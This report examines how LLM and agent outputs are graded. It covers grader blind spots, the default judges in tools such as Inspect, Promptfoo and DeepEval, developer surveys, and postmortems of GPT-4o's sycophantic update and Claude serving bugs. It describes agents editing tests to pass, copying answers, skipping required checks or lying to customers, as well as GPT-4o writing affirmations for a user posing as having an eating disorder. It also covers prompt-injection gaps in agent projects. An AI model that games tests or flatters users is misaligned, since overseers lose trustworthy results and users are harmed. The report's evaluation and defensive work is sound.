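These figures cover only patches that do not work properly. A project's maintainers may also reject a working patch because it is hard to read, does not fit the existing design, creates a security risk or changes more than it should, so 5.2% is not an estimate of how often they would reject a patch that passes. To measure that, researchers would have to show maintainers passing patches from agents along with patches by people, without saying which is which. The human patches are necessary for comparison because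 maintainers sometimes reject good work or disagree with each other.

Better tests can reduce the first kind of error. On KernelBench, for example, varying the shape of the input arrays exposes code that works for only one shape. Tests can also cover some of what maintainers look for, such as speed or known security flaws. But someone has to think of each requirement and write a test for it. And an agent that can edit the tests, as on SWE-Lancer, can get around all of them.

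### Failures that leave the right result

Suppose two agents change a customer's address and both leave the database in exactly the expected state, but only one verified the customer's identity first, as the policy requires. A grader that receives only the database must give both runs the same verdict, so it can't catch the violation without also failing the correct run. Among runs that end in the same state, its recall therefore equals its false-alarm rate, and both are zero if that state counts as a success. Neither more runs nor more accurate matching will fix this blind spot.

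The same reasoning applies to any failure that leaves no trace in the result the grader receives:

- an agent copies the answer, writes the expected output into its code or has already seen the task;
- it skips a required check or permission and nothing happens to go wrong;
- it lies to the customer, or shows one customer's data to another;
- it does damage outside the part of the system that the grader compares, or does something harmful and then reverses it;
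- it does nothing, or a fault stops it, in a task where doing nothing gives the right state.

Developers can detect some of these failures without paying for a judge. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking the parts of the system that should have stayed the same as well as the parts that should have changed. A program can also check a log of sent messages, payments and deleted files, or confirm that the agent called the identity check before it edited the address. These checks cost almost nothing per run, but someone has to specify each one in advance.

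False statements, copied answers and unanticipated misuse are harder to detect with a rule. A person, a model judge or a smaller trained detector has to read the transcript to find them. Even a perfect reader would miss anything the transcript does not record, such as a changed file that no tool reported.

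## What evaluation tools run by default and what needs an API key

A developer who wants a model to read transcripts, or to judge answers that a fixed rule can't check, has to choose that model and usually needs an API key for it. Evaluation tools differ a great deal in what they do by default when a developer doesn't choose.

The table compares five open-source tools. Inspect AI is a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, maintains lm-evaluation-harness, which runs standard benchmarks. Promptfoo and DeepEval test applications built on language models. NVIDIA's security scanner, garak, has more than 190 probes (attacks and other tests), each with its own detectors for failures.

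| Tool | Grader if the developer chooses none | Key needed for grading | Can the tested model grade itself? | If the key or verdict is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect AI 0.3.287 (October 31, 2026), model-graded scorer | The tested model | Only the tested model's own, if it has one | Yes, by default | Leaves out verdicts it can't read |
| lm-evaluation-harness (each task has its own version number) | The task's own metric, usually a comparison with a stored answer | None for most tasks | No | Runs normally |
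| Promptfoo (December 2026 documentation), `llm-rubric` | A judge that depends on which keys Promptfoo finds | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral or another provider | Yes, with some settings | Uses another provider's judge if it finds a key, and otherwise reports a failure |
| Promptfoo, `guardrails` | The safety filter of the tested model's provider | No separate key | No | Passes the output if there is no filter result |
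| garak (December 2026 documentation) | The probe's detectors, such as pattern matches | None for pattern matches | Not with pattern matches | Detectors that need a Google key are off by default |
| DeepEval 4.3.4 (November 2026) | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Yes, if the application also uses GPT-5.4 | Stops with an error |

### Judges that the developer did not choose

UK AISI's *Model Grading* explains how Inspect picks a judge. Inspect uses the model that the developer gave to the scorer or, if there isn't one, the model with the role "grader". If neither exists, Inspect uses the model under test, unless the developer has marked the role as required, in which case it raises an error.

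Self-grading is convenient because the developer already has access to the tested model. But a model that gets a fact wrong may well get it wrong again as the judge. The risk is smaller when the judge's prompt includes a reference answer, as Inspect's default prompt can, but tests for toxicity, flattery or refusals often have none.

Self-grading also makes comparisons between models unreliable, because each model has a different judge. When GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 graded the same sample in the MUSE tests, GPT-4o classified more than twice as many answers as fully compliant. Two equally safe models that graded themselves could therefore appear to differ widely.

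Promptfoo chooses its default judge based on the credentials on the developer's machine. Its *LLM Rubric* page lists GPT-5 for an OpenAI key, Claude Sonnet 5 for an Anthropic key and Gemini 2.5 Pro for a Google key, but its *Model-graded metrics* page lists GPT-6 Sol as the default OpenAI judge. Two developers on the same project could therefore run the same test file with different judges and get different results. A team that wants comparable results has to name the judge in its test file.

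Developers using Promptfoo can also make the tested model grade itself by accident. If a developer names the tested model in the `defaultTest.provider` setting and doesn't name a judge, that model both writes and grades the answers. Naming a separate judge in `defaultTest.options.provider` fixes this for ordinary tests but not for Promptfoo's automated attacks, because Promptfoo checks `defaultTest.provider` first for those.

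If a judge returns only a score from 0 to 1, Promptfoo passes any score above zero unless the developer has set a threshold. A developer who asks the judge for partial credit could therefore pass an answer that scored 0.1.

### When the verdict is missing

DeepEval needs an OpenAI key for its default judge and raises an error at run time without one, according to its *OpenAI* page. Developers are unlikely to mistake this error for a pass, but some workarounds are riskier.

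DeepEval's *Frequently Asked Questions* shows how to switch to a judge that runs on the developer's own machine, using a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as the example. Gao's small Qwen judges were larger than this and still missed most harmful answers. Weak judges also tend to return verdicts in the wrong format, and DeepEval suggests skipping the affected test cases as one fix. A developer who used a small judge and skipped those cases could get a clean result even though the judge had missed most failures and never graded others. Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, warned in older documentation that it could not guarantee evaluations would work as expected with a custom judge.

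Other tools handle missing verdicts differently. Promptfoo reports a failed judge call as a failed test, even when the test checks that something did not happen. Microsoft's *Grader* describes a judge that gives a score of zero after three failed attempts. When Inspect can't read a verdict, it marks the verdict as unscored and leaves it out of the results.

Suppose a judge returns no verdict on 20 of 200 outputs and flags 10 of the other 180. The reported failure rate is 15% if the tool counts missing verdicts as failures, 5.6% if it leaves them out, and 5% if it counts them as passes. Counting them as failures creates false alarms, but someone will probably investigate. The other two methods give a rate that looks normal but is too low if the judge refuses to grade the most harmful outputs, as some judges did in SORRY-Bench.

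Promptfoo's `guardrails` check can pass a response without checking anything. It reports whether the model provider's own safety filter flagged the exchange. If the response contains no filter result, Promptfoo treats it as not flagged and gives it a score of 1. Promptfoo advises developers to inspect an exported result before using this check to decide whether to release a model.

String matches can also pass outputs by mistake. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records that until version 0.3.277, released on October 6, 2026, Inspect's exact-match scorer could give a perfect score when normalization left the stored answer empty. Normalization is a cleaning step that usually removes differences such as punctuation.

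### A first run without a key

Suppose a developer uses Promptfoo to test a customer-service chatbot that runs on a local model. The developer has no API keys or logins that Promptfoo can use. The table shows what the documentation implies for six checks.

| Check | What happens | Failures it can report |
|---|---|---|
| `equals`: the category of a support request is "technical" | Runs | Wrong categories, plus false alarms on right answers in another format |
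| `contains`: an answer about spending limits includes "$500" | Runs | A missing figure, but not a false statement around the right one |
| `trajectory:tool-used`: the chatbot called the identity check | Runs if the chatbot records its steps | A skipped identity check |
| `llm-rubric`: the answer does not help with fraud | Fails because there is no judge | None, since good and bad answers both fail |
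| `moderation`: the answer is not harmful | Has no classifier to call | None |
| `guardrails`: the provider's filter did not flag the exchange | Passes if the local model returns no filter result | None |

This run can find wrong labels, missing text and skipped tool calls. Exact matching and tool checks cover some serious failures well, but the checks for open-ended harm return the same result for every output, so the run can't distinguish a safe answer from one that contains a phishing email. It also can't detect an invented refund policy, an insulting tone or a false claim that the chatbot has canceled an order, unless the developer predicts the wording.

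The developer will notice that the fraud check always fails, and may well delete it. They are less likely to notice the `guardrails` check because it passes. If the developer had put the local model in `defaultTest.provider`, the fraud check would have run too, with the chatbot's own model as the judge.

Adding an OpenAI key turns on Promptfoo's moderation check. The check then uses OpenAI's classifier by default, but Promptfoo recommends Meta's Llama Guard, which it considers substantially better. Llama Guard's categories include fraud, under non-violent crimes, but the 11 OpenAI categories on Promptfoo's *Moderation* page do not mention it. To use Llama Guard in this check, the developer needs a key from Replicate, which hosts models.

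### What a key involves besides price

An automatic choice of judge is a problem for privacy as well as consistency, because a company may allow its developers to send customers' messages to one provider but not another. If a developer removes an expired OpenAI key and still has an Anthropic key, Promptfoo's next run can send the same messages to Anthropic. Promptfoo's moderation check also switches from OpenAI to Microsoft's Azure service if a developer has set an Azure address for it.

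Someone also has to store the key safely and replace it when it expires. Promptfoo tells developers to keep the file containing the key out of version control, since anyone with access to the code could otherwise use the account. Renewing credentials can also interrupt tests. In October 2026, UK AISI fixed several bugs that made Inspect's requests to providers fail during a credential refresh.

Rate limits can stop a test that the team could easily afford. According to DeepEval, when an evaluation is stuck or very slow, the cause is almost always the judge's rate limit or quota, and it suggests sending fewer requests at once. In the forum post *How to Evaluate a Self-Evaluating RAG System using DeepEval / RAGAS*, Dhruv, who had no OpenAI key, asked how to avoid timeouts and whether any free judge was more stable than Gemini. One post doesn't show how common the problem is, but Dhruv was asking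 how to get the test to finish, not which judge was most accurate.

A hosted judge can also give different verdicts over time. Inspect runs its judge with the provider's usual settings, which often include some randomness, so grades on borderline answers can change between runs. Inspect adds a new random code to each default judge prompt so that the tested model can't forge the markers that separate its answer from the judge's instructions. This protection adds about 150 tokens to each prompt and stops Inspect from reusing stored verdicts.

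The provider may also retire the model that a default depends on. According to DeepEval's *2026* (2026) changelog, one group of metrics used the deprecated GPT-3.5 Turbo by default until November. The same month, DeepEval fixed a bug that reused old scores after a developer changed the grading instructions. A developer who tightened a rubric could have seen the old, more lenient scores.

### The closure of Perspective API

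Perspective API, the toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, will close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to another service. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests after February, so in December 2026 the service still works for existing users but is not an option for a team choosing a grader.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. It became popular partly because it was easy to use. It was free, answered in about 100 milliseconds and covered 18 languages, and researchers could ask for a larger quota. Hartmann and colleagues also attribute its success to Google's reputation and network effects, since researchers wanted scores they could compare with earlier work.

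Researchers still had to apply for access, and a new key could take up to an hour to work, according to Google's *Get started with Perspective API*. To have Google delete their text after scoring, users had to set an option in the request.

Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without giving users a way to stay on an old version. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of prompts, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number labeled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring the same outputs from 37 language models also changed the models' ranking on a toxicity benchmark.

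Perspective read only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that its published documentation did not mention. If a model apologized at length before writing a phishing email, the classifier might never have received the email.

Some developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data and then to grade the resulting models. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers on filtering and 61 on evaluating models. Using one classifier for both tasks has some of the weaknesses of self-grading. Toxic text that Perspective misses can stay in the training data, and it is likely to miss similar text when the model produces it.

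Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use them to check old results but not to grade new outputs.

OpenAI's moderation classifier is still free, but it could create a similar dependence. Hartmann and colleagues point out that developers call it by the name omni-moderation-latest, which allows OpenAI to change the model behind it. Meta's *Moderations* page describes a hosted service based on Llama Guard. If Meta closes that service, developers can keep using any version of Llama Guard they have downloaded.

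### Choosing a grader for access or price

Researchers sometimes choose a grader because others can use it. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) compared six graders with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and responses. Robey then chose Llama Guard to grade experiments with PAIR, a method that uses one language model to write jailbreaks for another, partly because Llama Guard's open weights let other researchers repeat the grading. For JailbreakBench, Robey reports success rates based on grades from Llama-3-70B, which also has open weights.

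How much accuracy a researcher loses depends on which open model they choose. In SORRY-Bench, Llama-3-70B came close to GPT-4o, while Llama-Guard-2 was barely better than keyword matching. But Llama-3-70B needs much more powerful hardware, so a team without it may still have to pay a company to run the model.

Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with clear version numbers for new projects, and human labels where possible. They cite EleutherAI's harness as an example of good record-keeping. Its contributors raise a task's version number whenever a change would break comparisons with earlier results, and they record the date and reason. Developers can then tell a change in the test from a change in the model.

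When a benchmark is large, price can determine which grader is used. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a shop owner's question about common shoplifting methods. It used keyword matching on all 80,000 prompts because that was fast and cheap. It also used GPT-4, because it could handle cases that keywords got wrong, but only on a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts and a separate set of 600 toxic ones.

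Keyword matching suits this test better than a test for harmful help, because here the refusal itself is the failure. On samples, Cui and colleagues found that keyword results differed from GPT-4's by 2.4% for one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.2% for Llama-3-70B. An error of about two percentage points hardly matters for a model that refuses half the prompts, as an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but it would make the result nearly useless for a model that refuses 3%.

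Grading every answer with a judge is much cheaper now. If all 32 models in the study answered all 80,000 prompts, a judge would have to grade 2.56 million answers. At the late-2026 prices used earlier, this would cost about $640 with GPT-6 Luna and $51,000 with Claude Fable 5.2. Researchers can no longer assume that a judge is too expensive for a benchmark of this size, although they would have to check that the cheaper judge is accurate enough.

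### Whether the default should need a key

A check that needs no API key can run on every code change, including those from outside contributors, and on data that the developer can't send to an outside service. If it uses fixed rules, it also gives the same result on every machine. LatticeFlow AI's *Model-as-a-Judge Scoring* recommends these cheaper rule-based graders whenever a check is exact, because a model judge adds a model call and its own biases.

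The argument is weaker for open-ended answers. DeepEval's developers say that, in their experience, judges are much better than traditional text-comparison scores when grading requires reasoning. They give no figures and sell a related service, but the human-label studies also found that string matching made many more errors than good judges on safety tests.

The number of failures a check catches also depends on how often it runs, and a judge that never runs because nobody has set up a key will catch none. With the recalls from the $20 example (0.05 for the string match and 0.9 for the judge) and the same number of outputs per run, the judge will catch more failures than a string match that runs on every code change, as long as the judge runs on more than about 1 in 18 changes. On a project with ten changes a day, a nightly judge would run often enough, provided that each run covers the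 combined effect of that day's changes.

Default checks that need no API key help developers who would otherwise run no checks, or who add an LLM judge later. They do harm if developers take a passing result to mean that they don't need a judge. If the tool instead reports an error about a missing key, developers don't get that false confidence, but some will remove the check.

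## What developers report and what their code shows

Defaults make some checks easier to set up than others, but teams can add their own checks. To find out which checks teams use, researchers have asked developers and read the tests in open-source projects. Model judges look common in one survey of developers but very rare in those tests.

### What teams say they do

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). They received 306 survey responses and based their main results on the 86 that described a system in production or in a pilot. The question about checking quality was in an optional second part, and only 31 of the 86 respondents answered it, with the option to select several methods. The table gives the published percentages, the number of people each one implies,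 and the range that a sample of this size supports.

| Method | Share | People, of 31 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human checking | 74% | 23 | 57% to 86% |
| Model-based checks, including model judges | 52% | 16 | 35% to 68% |
| Rule-based checks | 42% | 13 | 26% to 59% |
| Both human and model-based | 39% | 12 | 24% to 56% |

The counts for model-based and rule-based checks differ by only three people. Pan and colleagues also recruited through an agent summit, a meetup, an online course and their own networks, so the respondents may well know more about evaluation than most developers do.

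Of the 16 people who used model-based checks, 12 also used human checks. In the interviews, every team with a model judge paired it with human review. The judge gave each response a confidence score, and the team sent experts the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest. Without that sample, the experts would never see a failure that the judge had passed with high confidence.

The survey answers do not show how teams test a new version before release. Pan and colleagues asked respondents which methods "currently integrated into your system" gave them confidence in its output. Human checking can therefore include an engineer approving each action an agent proposes. That engineer grades live output, but the team may have no test to run when it changes the prompt or the model.

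The other two categories are also hard to interpret. Model-based checks include model judges and methods such as asking a model the same question several times and comparing the answers, so fewer than 52% may use a judge. The rule-based category lists grammar checks and rules for a particular field but not unit tests, so a team with thousands of unit tests could reasonably have left it blank.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare the results. Exact-match grading is free, but these teams could not use it because they had no stored answers to compare outputs with.

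Model judges were much rarer in a second set of interviews. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues spoke to 19 people who build products on existing language models (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Twelve began with "vibe checks", informal trials in which they judged whether the outputs seemed right. Seventeen collected user feedback, 15 worked with experts in the field and 13 used some kind of automated test, but only three used a model judge. Those judges scored answers for truthfulness and completeness, or checked whether the documents a chatbot had retrieved supported its answer. One participant rejected model judges as an untraceable "black box".

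Informal checks can be quite systematic. One designer building a writing assistant ran similar prompts for different fictional characters, recorded the results in a huge spreadsheet and scored each out of ten. The scores still depended on whether a line sounded like the character. Another participant used informal prompting to decide what to look for, then generated a larger set of responses with different models and settings for users to rate.

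Three of 19 interviewees is 16%, far below the 52% in the survey. Both samples are small, the survey's category is broader, and the interviews took place a few months earlier. Only four of the 19 interviewees were software engineers. The others were researchers, designers, data scientists and marketers, some of whom may not have known about every automated test their colleagues ran.

Teams at Microsoft also relied heavily on people in an earlier study cited by Van der Maden and colleagues. The study drew on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, and found that manual testing made up 76.6% of the effort. Only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms, and 46.5% reported choosing their metrics ad hoc.

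### What open-source projects contain

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) covers 157 open-source agent projects as they stood in May 2026. Each had at least 100 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity. A project can appear in more than one row of the table.

| Kind of test | Projects | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% | OpenHands checks that it cleans up old sandboxes (isolated workspaces) correctly |
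| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% | Browser Use checks that its agent cannot visit a blocked site |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team-like tests | 78 | 49.7% | Gemini CLI checks whether the agent chooses the expected tools |
| Prompt-injection, jailbreak or other adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% | oh-my-claudecode rejects file paths that contain line breaks or point outside the permitted folder |

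In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent will read. Dai and colleagues recorded 45 projects in which such untrusted text could influence a later action, such as running a command. They report that 97.8% of these projects, which would be 44 of the 45, had no test aimed at this problem. The cases needed review and were not confirmed vulnerabilities.

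The counts show which kinds of test a project has, but not whether the tests work or how often they run. A project with a single safety test counts the same as one with hundreds. Dai and colleagues did not count how many projects run each kind automatically, so the 87.3% is not the share that run conventional tests on every code change. They found candidate files using automated searches and a language model's summaries, and may have missed some tests even though people checked the results.

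*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted individual test functions instead of projects. The researchers collected tests from 39 frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents, and 439 applications built with them. The frameworks alone contained 15,964 test functions, so the researchers classified a random sample of 377 by hand.

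Checks like DeepEval's, which include model judges, made up about 1% of the tests, and tests of prompts were equally rare. In a sample of 377 functions, 1% is about four, so the true share could plausibly be from 0.4% to 2.7%. Over 70% of the testing effort went to predictable parts such as tools and workflows, and less than 5% to the part where the model plans what to do.

Developers often dealt with the model's variable output by loosening the test or replacing the model with a mock. A loose test might check only that an expected item appears somewhere in the result. A mock returns a fixed reply, which makes the test free, fast and repeatable, but the test then can't detect a change in the real model.

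Hasan and colleagues describe a hypothetical home assistant that turns on the lights when someone says it is too dark to read. After the provider updates the model without notice, the assistant sometimes asks instead whether the person would like the reading lamp on. A test that uses a fixed reply in place of the model's would still pass. To catch the change, the developer would have to send the request to the real model, but the grader could just check whether the assistant had called the light switch.

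In the last step of their selection, Hasan and colleagues started with 1,144 active applications that had at least two contributors. They kept the 439 that had two or more test files with names beginning with "test_", the standard in Python. The other 705, or 62%, may have named their test files differently, but many probably had few tests of any kind. The 1% figures therefore describe projects that already do some testing.

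### One project counted in different ways

Suppose a small team builds an agent that manages cloud servers. The team has 400 conventional test functions, and an engineer approves every command before the agent runs it. Before each release, someone also manually runs eval.py, a script that sends 200 outputs to a model judge.

| Study | How it would count this team | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
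| Pan and colleagues' survey | One system with human and model-based checks | When the judge runs, and whether the approvals test anything before release |
| Van der Maden and colleagues' interviews | Whatever the person interviewed describes | Checks that the person doesn't know about or mention |
| Dai and colleagues' review | One project with conventional tests and an evaluation | Whether anyone runs the script |
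| Hasan and colleagues' sample | No judge-based tests among 400 functions | The script, because its name doesn't begin with "test_" |

Model judges can therefore appear in half the systems in a survey and in 1% of test functions, and both figures can be correct. The share of functions is also a poor measure of how much output judges grade, because one script can use a judge to grade hundreds of outputs, while one conventional test may check a single date format.

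The studies also cover different groups. Pan and colleagues surveyed people with deployed or pilot systems, many of them at companies that keep their code private. These companies may run their judges on a hosted service or store their test data separately from their code. Public projects have a stronger reason to leave hosted judges out of their automatic tests, because by default those judges can't check changes from outside contributors.

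Human approval is easier to find in the code than human testing. Dai and colleagues found approval or authorization controls in 143 of the 156 projects whose agents could send data or trigger actions outside the project. Some of these controls ask a person to confirm an action. If a developer counts that confirmation as human checking in a survey, the survey answer will match the code, even if the project has no record of anyone reading outputs to test a new version.

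### Whether cost explains the choice

Conventional tests, which cost almost nothing to run, appear in 87% of Dai and colleagues' projects, while tests like DeepEval's make up about 1% of Hasan and colleagues' sample. This pattern is consistent with developers choosing checks by price, but also with them writing the tests they already knew how to write.

People were the most common graders in Pan and colleagues' survey, which is hard to explain by price, since a person's verdict cost $5 in the earlier examples and a frontier judge's cost $0.02. Human grading was also somewhat more common among deployed systems than across the whole survey, which included prototypes and research projects. Teams apparently accept a more expensive grader when real users depend on the result.

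The work of setting up a grading method may matter more than the price of each grade. A developer can read 20 outputs without a new account, stored answers or code, and the company already pays the developer's salary. An LLM judge is cheap per grade, but someone has to write its prompt, label examples to test it and decide what to do with its scores. This would explain why so many teams begin with vibe checks, even though reading every output soon becomes far more expensive than using a judge.

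Developers' accounts of cost fit this explanation better than one based on the price of judge calls. Ten of van der Maden and colleagues' 19 participants described technical or operational barriers. Their examples were experts who are expensive to recruit, testers who find the work boring, city governments whose hardware cannot run a language model, and API errors that interrupt tests. Pan and colleagues' interviewees said the cost of running their agents was negligible next to the pay of the doctors or engineers who would otherwise do the work. A team that pays for a frontier model on those grounds could probably also afford to use one to grade a sample of its agent's outputs.

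Most of those teams would not need a new account either, because 17 of the 20 already used a closed model from an outside company and could usually have run a judge with the same provider. Permission to share data could still be a problem, because 69% of the deployed systems in the survey retrieved confidential or sensitive information. One healthcare team had addressed this with a contract that barred its provider from training on patients' records, but such a contract would not automatically cover a judge from a different company.

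#### Labels and definitions

Some teams lack the answers a grader would need. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, teams in regulated fields had no public data to use, and two teams described spending months collecting and labeling examples. Developers of an insurance agent might learn of a mistake only when a payment was lost or a patient's approval was delayed. Developers of coding agents have a much easier task because they can compile the code and run its tests within minutes.

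Thirteen of van der Maden and colleagues' participants had trouble defining what a good output was. One worked on a music catalog, where a list of forbidden words would block ordinary lyrics and even artists' names. On another team, engineers and product managers discovered in a meeting that they had been using the same words for different qualities, a disagreement that a cheaper judge would not have settled. The team eventually chose to measure groundedness, meaning whether the customer's own documents support an answer, partly because people objected to it least.

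#### Distrust of automatic scores

Some developers distrust automatic scores whatever they cost. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study of people who worked on text generation before the language model boom that began in 2022. In that study, 71% trusted manual inspection more than automated methods, even though manual inspection was more expensive. Many automatic scores of that period counted the words an output shared with a reference text, which a laptop can do for free.

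They may well have been right, given how often string matching disagreed with human labels in the safety studies. Model judges are often more accurate, but a developer needs labels to test whether a particular judge is good enough. A team with no labels therefore has good reason to distrust a judge, which makes these two explanations hard to separate.

#### Results that nobody can use

In van der Maden and colleagues' interviews, 17 of the 19 participants said that teams did not know what to do with evaluation results, the most common complaint. A low score could come from the prompt, the model, its settings or the system that retrieves documents, and developers can't tell which one to change from a single number such as 4.6 out of 10. One participant asked what the team would do if groundedness came out at 0.5. Nobody had a plan beyond watching for trends, and nobody would say whether a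 bad score would lead the company to withdraw the product.

A check isn't worth running, even with a free grader, if nobody will act on the result. One participant solved this by listing the outcomes to prevent, turning each into a requirement, and linking every test to a requirement, so a failed test showed which one the product didn't meet. Another preferred a model's feedback when it quoted specific strengths and weaknesses instead of giving a score. Both methods take more work to set up than a single rating, but they make each failure much more useful.

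#### Free tests that nobody has written

If price were the main obstacle, developers would at least thoroughly test the parts of an agent that they can check for free. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how thoroughly ten widely used open-source agents were tested in one such part, the ordinary code that handles a model's output, such as code that reads a requested tool call and runs the right tool. A developer can test this code with a made-up model reply and a fixed rule, so the test needs neither a judge nor an API key.

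On average, the existing tests ran only 44% of the lines in this code and caught 34% of the small artificial faults that the researchers inserted into it. RD-Agent's tests ran 5% of these lines and caught 4% of the faults, while Kimi Code's ran 93% and caught 71%, so thorough testing is possible.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the gap to how hard it is to build a realistic test. The made-up reply must have the right structure, and the rest of the agent must be in the state the code expects. They built HarnessTester, which gives a language model explicit descriptions of those requirements to help it write tests. Its tests caught 43 of 250 past bugs, compared with 2 for the best general-purpose test generator. It also found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the agents. Of these, 88 were new, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted.

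The cost of grading also doesn't seem to explain why prompt-injection tests are rare. Only eight of the 157 projects had any, yet such tests can cost almost nothing to run. Those in oh-my-claudecode, for example, check how the program assembles a prompt and which file paths it accepts. Someone has to think of the attack and write the test first, and cheaper judge calls would not change that.

#### What would isolate the effect of cost

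Hasan and colleagues suggest that developers rarely use tools like DeepEval because they don't know about them. The researchers classified code and didn't ask its developers for reasons, so this explanation is a guess. Explaining the low use by cost would also be a guess. Interviewers can ask for reasons, but the people they interview may not know which one mattered most. Van der Maden and colleagues' participants often gave several reasons, and 13 also said they had trouble choosing an evaluation method.

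A more direct test would change only the price. Researchers could give free judge access to a random half of a group of projects, then compare how many in each half add judge-based checks and how often they run them. If few of the projects with free access added any, price could not be the main obstacle. Giving some of those projects a working judge prompt and labeled examples as well would show how much the setup matters.

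None of these studies varied the cost of a check. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026), which describes how to test agents with mocks and recorded steps, leaves measuring cost savings to future work. Researchers could get weaker evidence from project histories by checking whether projects added judges after prices fell. But judges also became more accurate and better known over the same period, so an increase in their use would not show that price was the reason.

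Cui and colleagues did give price as a reason for using keyword matching on the full OR-Bench set. They had a very large number of outputs to grade and a judge that already worked, so the main decision left was how much to spend on each verdict. A team that grades a million live replies a day is in a similar position, but most of the teams in these interviews had not yet decided what to measure.

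## Failures that passed routine checks

OpenAI and Anthropic can pay for far more grading than most of the teams in those interviews. Yet both have released changes that made their models worse, even though most of their routine checks had found nothing wrong beforehand. Both companies have published which checks they ran and what the results were, so we can ask whether cheaper grading would have helped.

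A failure can get past a developer's checks for four reasons:

- No check looked for it.
- A check looked for it but was too insensitive, for example because it used too few outputs or a grader with low recall.
- A good enough check existed but ran too rarely or too late.
- Someone saw a warning sign, and the team released the change anyway.

Expensive grading can cause a check to miss failures or catch them late, since a team can save money by grading fewer outputs or grading less often. The expense doesn't explain why a team would disregard a warning it already had.

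### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

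OpenAI had run four kinds of check before the launch.

| Check | What it looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Skill at math, coding and chat, plus personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| Spot checks by experts, or "vibe checks" | Whether the model seemed helpful and respectful in use | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
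| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The A/B test was a poor way to find this failure, because people often like being flattered. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and it believes this probably made the model more agreeable. The test therefore measured user approval, which OpenAI had already partly trained the model to win. Testing on more users would have cost more and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

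The expert testers gave only a vague warning. Sycophancy did not come up explicitly in their testing, and some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone, even though the evaluations and A/B test looked good. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers.

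How bad OpenAI's mistake was depends on how often its testers had also been uneasy about updates that turned out well, which OpenAI doesn't report. Their comments were weak evidence if they were uneasy about most new versions, but OpenAI should have given the comments much more weight if such unease was rare.

Early usage and user feedback made the problem clear to OpenAI by Sunday, April 27, soon after the update became public. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It promised to let behavior problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and planned a trial phase for some updates in which volunteers could give feedback before release.

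The price of grading can't explain much of this. Xie and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a GPT-4o judge cost about 0.7 cents per answer, so grading 1,000 replies for flattery would have cost about $7. OpenAI would also have had to write the prompts, define sycophancy and check the judge against human labels, but it already employed people who studied the subject. It had not made passing a sycophancy test a condition of release, and when testers raised a vaguer concern, it overruled them.

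### Three bugs in how Anthropic served Claude

In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a routing error that sent some requests to the wrong servers and two errors in how the model chose its next token. The models had not changed, so testing a new model before release could not have found the bugs.

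The routing error lasted longest. It affected Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, according to a status notice that Willison quoted in *Anthropic status* (2025). It affected a small percentage of requests at first but became more common from August 29. It peaked at 16% of requests to that model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

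Users noticed first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and didn't start investigating until late August. On September 12, 38 days after the first bug appeared, Anthropic's status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), reported that the company had found the causes and put fixes in place for all of them.

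Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a grader that checks only the final answer would pass a response that went wrong partway through but ended correctly.

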